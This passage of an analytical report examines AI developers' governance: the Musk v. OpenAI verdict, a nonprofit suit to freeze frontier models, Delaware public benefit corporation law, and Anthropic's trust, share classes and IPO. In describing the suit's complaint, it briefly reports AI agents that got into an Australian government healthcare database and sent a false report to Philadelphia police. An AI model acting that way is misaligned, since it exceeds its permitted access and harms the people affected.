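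OpenAI's lawyers also stressed that Musk had founded a competitor, xAI, before he sued. William Savitt, who led the defense, called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk's motive helps to explain why courts are reluctant to let private individuals enforce a charitable trust, though it has no bearing on whether OpenAI broke one. Few donors could pay for a case like this, and Musk stood to gain commercially if OpenAI lost.

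The states could still sue even though Musk was too late. A judgment normally binds only the parties and those legally tied to them. Neither attorney general was a party, and California's had declined to join the case. California's attorney general also has far more time than Musk did, because section 12596 of the Government Code allows ten years for a suit to enforce a charitable trust or recover charitable property. A claim about the for-profit company that OpenAI created in 2019 could remain open until 2029, and one about the recapitalization until October 2035.

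In Delaware, Jennings could invoke a common-law rule that exempts the state from ordinary time limits on lawsuits unless a statute applies them to it. A judge might still count a long delay against her when deciding whether to undo a completed deal.

Musk is wrong that the verdict itself frees charities from their obligations. But the attorneys general had promised not to oppose the recapitalization, and that promise is a much bigger obstacle to a state lawsuit than anything the jury decided. A private donor's missed deadline matters much more in practice if the officials who still have time to sue have already settled.

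### What the trial revealed

Jennings and Bonta investigated OpenAI for more than a year without publishing findings about how its leaders had treated the nonprofit. Musk's lawyers, by contrast, could obtain private documents and question those leaders under oath in public.

Brockman's personal journal was the most damaging document for OpenAI. In November 2017 he wrote that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if it planned to become a benefit corporation months later, according to The Next Web. In another entry he described starting a for-profit without Musk as "morally bankrupt". Brockman also disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That is about 3.5 percent of the company's $852 billion valuation.

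Altman admitted under cross-examination that he had "told the occasional lie", and five witnesses described him as dishonest. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that he had spent months collecting evidence of what he considered a pattern of deception before the board dismissed Altman in 2023. The 2025 agreement relies heavily on OpenAI's directors and managers to interpret their own duties, so their honesty matters to how well it will work.

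Some of the evidence hurt Musk's case. OpenAI's witnesses testified that he had demanded control of a for-profit version of OpenAI and had tried to merge the project into Tesla, his car company. This testimony made it harder to believe that he had given money on the condition that OpenAI would always remain a nonprofit.

Kolter and Taylor also testified at the trial about the current safeguards, and the trial produced the evidence on executives' outside investments that campaigners took to Bonta. The case settled few legal questions, but outsiders learned a great deal from it that the states' supervision had not revealed.

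Before the trial, Musk's lawyers asked the judge to exclude documents about the attorneys general's review. When she asked how they would handle the October 2025 recapitalization, they said they would mention it without going into much detail. Outsiders therefore learned more from the trial about the founders' intentions in 2017 than about whether 26 percent of the shares was a fair price for the nonprofit's old claim.

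### A lawsuit that does not depend on charity law

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta used against OpenAI four days later, so unlike Public Citizen's earlier appeals to the attorneys general, it does not depend on charitable assets.

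According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs list five practices they consider unlawful, including developing AGI or superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. But a practice is "unlawful" only if it breaks some other law, and California has no statute against building AGI. The plaintiffs probably hope to rely on nuisance law. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems, which closely follows California's legal definition of a nuisance.

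The four nonprofits also have to show standing. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the dangers of the companies' models. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) supports this argument. In that case, the state's supreme court accepted that an organization can lose money in this way when its staff spend time countering a threat to its existing mission. The spending must not be for the lawsuit itself, and the plaintiffs will have to connect it to each company they are suing.

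Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies and their leaders. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also cites Anthropic's stock market filing, which warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. These statements make it hard for the companies to dismiss the danger, but warnings about the future do not prove that a company is breaking the law now.

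The complaint's introduction also describes harm that has already happened, starting with the Hugging Face attack. Other examples include an AI agent that got into an Australian government healthcare database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The specific incidents in that introduction all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so the plaintiffs will need comparable evidence against the other three developers.

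Even if the plaintiffs prove their case, a judge may hesitate to grant what they want. OpenAI objected to Musk's request for court supervision because it would have required a judge to review business decisions indefinitely. An order against five companies would make this problem larger, because someone would have to decide which models counted as new and when development could resume. A narrower order on testing or internet access would be easier to enforce.

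The suit avoids the main obstacle Musk faced because the plaintiffs do not claim to speak for a charity. Their theory applies whether a developer has a nonprofit parent, is a PBC or has never promised to put a mission first. A win could restrain all five companies, but it would not make OpenAI keep its promises to the nonprofit or establish what those promises require.

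## What public benefit corporation law requires and who can enforce it

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). Their promises to benefit humanity rest partly on sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation law, which allow directors to give up profit for a mission but do little to require it. Only shareholders can sue over neglect of the mission, and they would struggle to win. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually end a company's PBC status.

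### The balancing duty

Section 365(a) of *Public Benefit Corporations*, in the Delaware Code, requires directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit, but does not rank or weight them. A board that ignored either its investors or its mission would breach this duty. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation therefore needed a separate clause to make directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.

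A company also chooses its own public benefit. Section 362 accepts any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly so that humanity gains in the long run. A board could cite that purpose to justify delaying a powerful model because it might be dangerous, or releasing it because a less careful competitor would otherwise release one first.

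Section 363 of the statute bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC, so a charity like OpenAI's cannot become one by merger.

Directors largely evaluate their own work. At least every two years, they must give shareholders a statement of their objectives for the public benefit, the standards they adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. Delaware does not require the company to publish the statement or use an outside standard. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) contrasted this with many other states, which require outside evaluations and public annual reports. OpenAI must publish a report every year only because of the 2025 agreement.

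### Who can sue

Under section 367, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they own at least 2 percent of the company's shares, alone or together, on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 percent, as it is for any company worth more than $100 million. Delaware's latest changes to its corporation law, described in Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), do not affect this threshold.

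Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Two percent of the company would have cost $30 billion. But at the November 20 closing price of $88.91 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), a plaintiff needs only about 22,500 shares to reach $2 million. A pension fund could easily hold that many, and 225 people with 100 shares each could qualify together.

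Shareholders in an unlisted company cannot use the $2 million alternative. At the $852 billion valuation that CBS News reported in June 2026, 2 percent of OpenAI was worth about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft own far more than that, but employees and smaller investors would have to combine very large holdings to reach 2 percent. If OpenAI completes its planned listing, the threshold will fall to $2 million.

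Plaintiffs must also meet the usual conditions for a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. Section 327 generally requires them to have owned shares when the directors made the decision they challenge. A campaign group that bought $2 million of stock after a company released a dangerous model would probably be too late to challenge the release this way.

The people the mission is supposed to help cannot sue over a failure to balance. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person because that person has an interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. Section 367 then limits these lawsuits to shareholders. The public cannot sue under charity law either, but the attorney general can act on its behalf. The PBC statute gives no public official that role. Someone injured by an AI system can still sue the company for negligence, as they could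 any other business.

California is more generous about who can sue its benefit corporations. Section 14623 of the California Corporations Code lets any shareholder or director bring a claim, and a company's articles or bylaws can extend that right to others. A founder could use this to let an independent safety organization sue, although the company would not owe damages for failing to create a public benefit. These rules do not govern OpenAI or Anthropic, which are Delaware companies.

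### Why a shareholder would struggle to win

The safe harbor in section 365(b) treats directors as having met their duties if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not normally count as a conflict of interest, so directors whose wealth depends on the share price can still use this defense.

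The leading case on these conditions involved MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. At the start of 2025, it urgently needed cash to comply with the terms of its debt. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered new money if they could convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into shares. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 funding round, and the conversion would give them almost 85 percent of the company.

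In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, holders of nearly 30 percent of a company's stock sued after a committee of three independent directors approved a deal without a stockholder vote. Owners of more than half the stock had asked for one. In July 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case before trial.

The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested. They argued that it should have looked harder for a better deal, but this concerned only shareholders' financial interests. Cook held that to show the directors were not properly informed, the plaintiffs had to allege facts about all three interests that the law requires directors to balance. He also interpreted the "sound judgment" condition as the traditional test for corporate waste, under which a decision fails only if the company received essentially nothing in return.

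A lawsuit over an AI company's mission would presumably be about safety instead of price, but the directors would have the same defense. Suppose they read a safety team's warning about a new model, compare it with a revenue forecast and approve the release. They are informed, and their decision isn't waste because the company earns money from it. The plaintiffs would probably have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest or never seriously considered the warning.

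Evidence of that would mostly be in the company's own files. Delaware shareholders can request certain records before they sue, and Cook criticized MPower's shareholders for not trying. The law firm Akerman has since advised that the minutes of PBC board meetings should reflect the balancing. The advice may encourage some directors to think harder about the mission, but a less conscientious board can also learn from it what to write down.

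A successful lawsuit might not produce any money either. Many companies' certificates of incorporation protect directors from paying damages for mistakes made in good faith. Section 365(c) extends this protection to failures to meet the balancing requirement, as long as the directors have no conflict of interest and the certificate does not provide otherwise. Shareholders could still ask a judge to stop a decision.

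The safe harbor can also protect investors. The plaintiffs accused MPower's lenders of helping the directors breach their duties, but Cook dismissed this claim because he had found no breach. By the same reasoning, if directors qualified for the safe harbor, shareholders could not win this kind of claim against an investor who pressed the board to put revenue ahead of safety.

Shareholders also have little financial reason to sue over a neglected mission, since winning could reduce the company's profits and the value of their shares. MPower's shareholders sued because the deal diluted their stakes.

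Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that no court decision had directly addressed their directors' duties until the MPower decision. The paper is by partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised Anthropic on its listing. For 13 years, then, no Delaware court gave direct guidance on what happens when a board neglects its public benefit, and the MPower complaint did not raise that question. Some disputes may have ended in private settlements, but the lack of rulings is at least as likely to reflect the obstacles to suing as good behavior by boards.

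### How a company can leave the form

A PBC can become an ordinary corporation by amending its certificate or through a merger. Until 2020, holders of two-thirds of the outstanding shares had to approve this. A change to the law signed on July 16, 2020 reduced the requirement to a majority, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). A company can still set a higher threshold in its certificate, as JD Supra noted.

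The amendment also ended special appraisal rights for these conversions, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). Appraisal lets shareholders who object to a transaction receive the cash value of their shares, as set by a court. Without these special rights, a company no longer has to pay objectors when it becomes a public benefit corporation or stops being one.

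These changes made it easier for companies to become PBCs as well as to give up that status. Veeva Systems, an already publicly traded software company, became a PBC in 2021. But a PBC's commitment to its mission is less reliable if the company can easily give up the status. The statute does not require the state or the mission's beneficiaries to approve such a conversion, and the company keeps all its assets. Musk's xAI, a Nevada company, has already given up PBC status. The OpenAI Foundation's veto over changes to the mission would probably let it block a conversion, but that protection comes from the 2025 agreement, not the statute.

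A charity faces much stricter rules, at least on paper.

| | Delaware PBC | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty | Balance profit, the people affected and the stated benefit | Use the assets only for the charitable purpose |
| Payments to owners | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Who can enforce the purpose | Shareholders with enough stock | The attorney general, plus directors and a few others in California |
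| Required report | To shareholders, at least every two years | Usually a public tax return every year |
| Abandoning the purpose | Usually needs a majority of the shares | Assets must stay in charitable use |

### Whether the form changes conduct

Research on PBCs offers better evidence about their investors than about their behavior. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon studied investment in PBCs, including by venture capital firms, in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021). They found that investors increasingly accepted that a PBC could earn an adequate return, but thought the legal form might be only a secondary factor in venture capitalists' decisions. They also expected investment to stay concentrated in smaller, newer firms in the medium term. OpenAI and Anthropic have since become very large exceptions.

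We cannot tell from investors' acceptance whether a PBC treats its customers better or takes fewer risks than an ordinary company would. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar companies that did and did not become PBCs over the following years. Even then, better conduct by the PBCs would not prove that the law had caused it, because companies that choose the form may already care more about their missions.

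*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report published by the AI Now Institute, compares the business structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. It concludes that structure alone does not force these companies to act on their missions and that their safeguards cannot withstand financial pressure. Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of the PBC form, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic have added their own safeguards and Google DeepMind, as part of Google, has no comparable form. The report is more useful as evidence against relying on structure alone than as a measure of how much difference the statute makes.

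Legal scholars disagree more about what to conclude from the statutes than about the statutes themselves. Dorff, who wrote a book about public benefit corporations, calls the statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". In *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff* (2026), Joo agrees but is less optimistic, arguing that at best they help companies that already want to act responsibly. *A Strong First Step* (2026), another essay that discusses Dorff's book, is more favorable, arguing that boards that take the duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit. That is plausible, but it assumes a willing board, when the public most needs protection from boards that don't take the duty seriously.

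### The case for the form

Public benefit corporation law can legally protect directors who want to pursue a mission, even if it cannot force them to do so. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only as a way to benefit shareholders. This rarely matters in daily business, because a board can usually argue that safety or a good reputation will eventually benefit shareholders. It matters much more when someone offers to buy the company. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware case, directors who decide to sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available.

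In the MPower case, Cook ruled that PBC directors have no such duty. He left open whether courts should still examine a sale more closely than an everyday business decision. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm known for defending companies against takeovers, took the ruling to mean that PBC directors "can and must balance" shareholders' interests with the others when they sell a company.

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain how a PBC differs from an ordinary corporation. He said Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. A PBC's directors could have weighed that concern against the price. The board of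 an AI company organized as a PBC could likewise reject a buyer who planned to close its safety teams.

The form also helps a board resist activist shareholders, who buy stock and then press for cost cuts or a sale. Directors can reply that they have a legal duty to consider other interests, and the safe harbor makes it hard to punish them in court for doing so. Ortutay reported that shareholders generally dislike the form because it gives the board more power.

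But unless a company has special voting arrangements, shareholders who can't win in court can still vote to replace its directors with people who will accept a takeover bid or propose giving up PBC status. Little is also known about how large listed PBCs handle this pressure. The examples Ortutay gave, including Veeva, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

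Directors' freedom to consider more than price does not always help a company's mission. In the MPower case, it protected directors who gave two lenders control of the company, and the plaintiffs never asked the court to consider how the deal would affect the students MPower was supposed to serve. Whether directors use this freedom for the mission or for investors depends heavily on who appoints them.

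## Anthropic's trust, founder share and stock market listing

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, elect four of its seven directors. Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, its seven co-founders have controlled the vote that elects the other three. This keeps outside investors from taking over the board. But the board and employees can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats, and the trust needs that seat for a majority.

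### How Anthropic designed the trust

Anthropic planned for such a body almost from the start. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A funding round in 2021, then spent two years testing and improving the legal structure. In 2023 it created a special Class T stock and gave it to a trust with five trustees.

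Anthropic reasoned that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so boards have strong reasons to favor shareholders over others, even in a PBC. It meant the trust to be "a different kind of stockholder", one with no money at stake. It wanted the trustees to prepare for extreme events, for example by making sure managers had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. It did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business.

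*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes it as a "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. That purpose matches the company's own and includes shareholders' returns. The trustees must therefore see that Anthropic balances profit with its mission, but they have no duty to put the mission first, whereas OpenAI's directors must do so in safety and security decisions.

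Anthropic can sue to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The lawyers mention no such right for the public or an attorney general. *AI Lab Watch*, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, raised the concern that shareholders could use their right to sue to undermine the trust. According to a later comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an independent person told the commenter that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules, though the commenter had not verified this.

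The trust was supposed to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and then three. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, it was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps until May 2024.

### Who the trustees are and what they can find out

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano left in April 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

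When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, Shah, the chair, was the only original trustee left. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other three trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January, was no longer a trustee.

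Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to Zinner. Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Under the 2023 design, they must also consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. The OpenAI nonprofit's directors choose one another in much the same way, and they approved the recapitalization despite their independence.

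The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what support is reasonable.

Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain major steps. The charter that *AI Lab Watch* obtained gave the trust five days to respond before the company sold or transferred stock with at least half of the votes. Shortly before the listing, the charter also required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

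The five days' notice gives the trustees time to act, but not a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust as able to stop company decisions. The trust would presumably have to do this through the directors it elects. If those directors disagreed with the trustees, the trustees would have little time to replace them.

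### The five classes of stock

Anthropic's final prospectus is dated November 18, 2026, and its shares began trading the next day, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. The company expected to receive about $117 billion after fees, including proceeds from a private sale to suppliers. The table shows how the listing separated voting rights from rights to profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
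|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
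| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic both have stock called Class N, but OpenAI's gives its Foundation the power to appoint directors, while Anthropic's has almost no votes.

Amazon and Google, both suppliers to Anthropic, owned 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent of the company after the listing, but they cannot use their Class N shares to elect directors. This removes one obvious threat to the mission, though both companies have other sources of influence. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

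If the board delayed a model for safety reasons, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers, and it could lose funding by missing a revenue target. Zinner cautions that these contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Why public shareholders cannot fill a seat

The general vote elects three directors. If a pension fund bought 10 percent of the Class A stock, for roughly $100 billion at the listing price, it would have 4.99 percent of the general vote, because Class A as a whole has 49.9 percent. Even if every other Class A holder joined the fund, the founders' single share would outvote them by 50.1 percent to 49.9. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that they generally could not change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

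The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion together. At $83 a share, a $1.5 trillion company has about 18 billion shares, about a third of them Class N. The founders would then hold about 14 percent of Class A, which would add 7 percentage points to their vote and bring it to about 57 percent.

Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah decide how to cast the Class F vote, and *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven are enough. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. Only then would the pension fund's 10 percent of Class A count as 10 percent of the general vote.

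The Class F share has no expiration date and does not depend on how much stock the founders keep. It disappears once fewer than three founders have been at the company for 90 days. If a majority of the remaining founders can direct the share, two people could one day control 50.1 percent of the vote. After the share disappears, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Staggered terms make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace a board quickly.

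Anthropic defends this arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, another Reuters report, published by The Jerusalem Post. It told investors that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, even in the long term. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. But each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so the fifth they kept would be worth about $4 billion. That would still give them a large financial interest in the company, while Anthropic requires its trustees to be financially disinterested.

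### The seat that decides the majority

The trust has less control over its fourth seat than over the other three. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for this "designated" director and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Employees presumably get this vote through their Class E stock.

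Suppose the founders' three directors want to release a model and the trust's other three want to wait. The designated director sides with the founders, so the trustees decide to replace that director. If the committee objects and the employees side with the committee, the director stays and the founders' side wins four to three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and this is one way they could do it.

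Under the rule as TechCrunch described it, the founders and employees could block the trust's decision on the fourth seat, but the founders could not fill the seat themselves. The trust could also still remove a director for misconduct. Even so, the possibility of a block makes the trust's right to elect a majority weaker than it first appears.

Nasdaq rules normally require independent directors to oversee nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". It used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choices.

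There is a reasonable case for involving employees. They know more about the company's models than a part-time trustee does, and many may have joined because of its mission. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff helped reverse a board decision even though they had no formal vote. Anthropic at least limits its employees' vote to one seat. But employees who own shares also have money at stake, as OpenAI's did during that dispute.

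Vacancies can also weaken the trust. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break most ties. The trust had not fully used its right to elect a majority. A September draft of the filing, seen by Reuters, instead counted an unnamed director among the three whom shareholders would elect after the listing. If that was the only vacancy, Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investor Spark Capital, would have to hold one of the trust's seats or leave the board.

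### Who can change or dissolve the trust

The trust can protect the mission against shareholders only if shareholders cannot easily abolish it. The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could make changes without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong.

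Anthropic did not publish how large that majority had to be. The blog AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The blog later obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and published its thresholds for amending the trust's powers.

| Whose votes | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
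|---|---|---|
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75 percent |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50 percent |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75 percent |
| Alternative to all three: all general votes together | 75 percent | 85 percent |

Shareholders had to meet either all of the first three conditions or the alternative. The charter also required approval from 75 percent of the directors, or four votes on a five-member board, so the trust's three directors could have blocked an amendment once they were in place. But these rules protected only the charter. The separate trust agreement, which *AI Lab Watch* could not obtain, might have offered an easier way to make changes.

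By October 2026 the charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, according to loops. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. Loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished on October 7. The trust also appeared to have signed a voting agreement that could in theory limit whom it elects, and that agreement was unpublished too.

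The old percentages cannot apply unchanged to the listed company, because they partly depended on preferred stock, which is not among its five share classes. Reuters reported that Anthropic had planned in its filing for the possible loss of the Class T share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Reuters did not report how large a vote this would take. Without the trust, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but no one independent would choose the directors.

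If dissolving the trust requires a majority of the general vote, outside investors cannot do it alone, because the founders hold more than half. If the old 85 percent threshold still applied and counted the Class F share, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A, or about 70 percent of its votes, including their own Class A votes. That would be difficult but possible, especially if the trustees had made an expensive decision that most investors opposed. A rule that excluded the Class F share or let each class vote separately would give a different result.

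The founder share therefore protects the trust well against outside investors. The trust's protection against the founders depends on the exact amendment rule, so anyone who wants to rely on the trust or copy it should examine that rule first.

### Whether the trustees know enough about AI

Mowshowitz wrote that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's filing describes the trust as a group with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The October trustees have expertise in the last three fields, but none of them built a career in AI safety as Christiano had.

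The trustees elect directors and do not evaluate models, so judgment and independence may matter more than technical knowledge. Their other experience is also relevant, since Bernanke won a Nobel Prize for his work on how banks contribute to financial crises and Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, he argued that AI's effects would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it".

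That defense would be stronger if the directors had the missing expertise. In October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the Trump White House. Narasimhan knows a heavily regulated industry in which safety failures can kill people. But unlike Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's equivalent committee, neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so they must rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to explain the technical risks.

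### The pause commitments and the November statement

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Because these were in a company policy, Anthropic could drop them without the large majorities needed to change the trust. A trust that elects directors can preserve such a commitment only by choosing directors who want to keep it.

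Anthropic argues that slowing down works only if its competitors do too. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but wants any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry. A lab that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But every leading lab can make this argument, and then none of them has to stop. Mowshowitz also identified recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

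On November 18, the date of the final prospectus, critics released a public statement, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

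The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably do not agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Their shared verdict also does not rule out that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published three weeks before the statement, credits the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture but considers that culture inadequate. It says a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

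Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is stronger evidence about the company's structure than the number of signatures. Anthropic had a PBC charter, a disinterested trust and founders who had long warned about AI's dangers, yet when its competitors kept going, it gave up the commitment that would have hurt its business most. The structure may still have helped in ways outsiders cannot see, for example by making managers more cautious about particular releases.

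### Did OpenAI's experience shape the design?

Anthropic created the trust two years before OpenAI's recapitalization, and before OpenAI dismissed Altman in November 2023, so neither event can have inspired it. OpenAI's earlier history is a more plausible influence, because all seven of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, a year after it created its capped-profit business. They had seen a nonprofit board control a company that needed investors' money. But neither Anthropic's 2023 account of the trust nor its lawyers' account mentions OpenAI.

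The founder share came after the recapitalization, but this is weak evidence that the recapitalization influenced it, because founders of technology companies often keep extra votes when they go public. Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's arrangement with those of Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and *The New York Times*, and cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic would have had good reason to do the same even if OpenAI had never restructured.

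The employee vote could be a response to OpenAI's staff forcing Altman's return, but Anthropic has not publicly made that connection either. Anthropic may even have influenced OpenAI. OpenAI's Class N stock serves a similar purpose to the Class T stock that Anthropic introduced in 2023, and Altman had cited Anthropic in defending the move to a PBC.

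## Structures chosen by other AI developers

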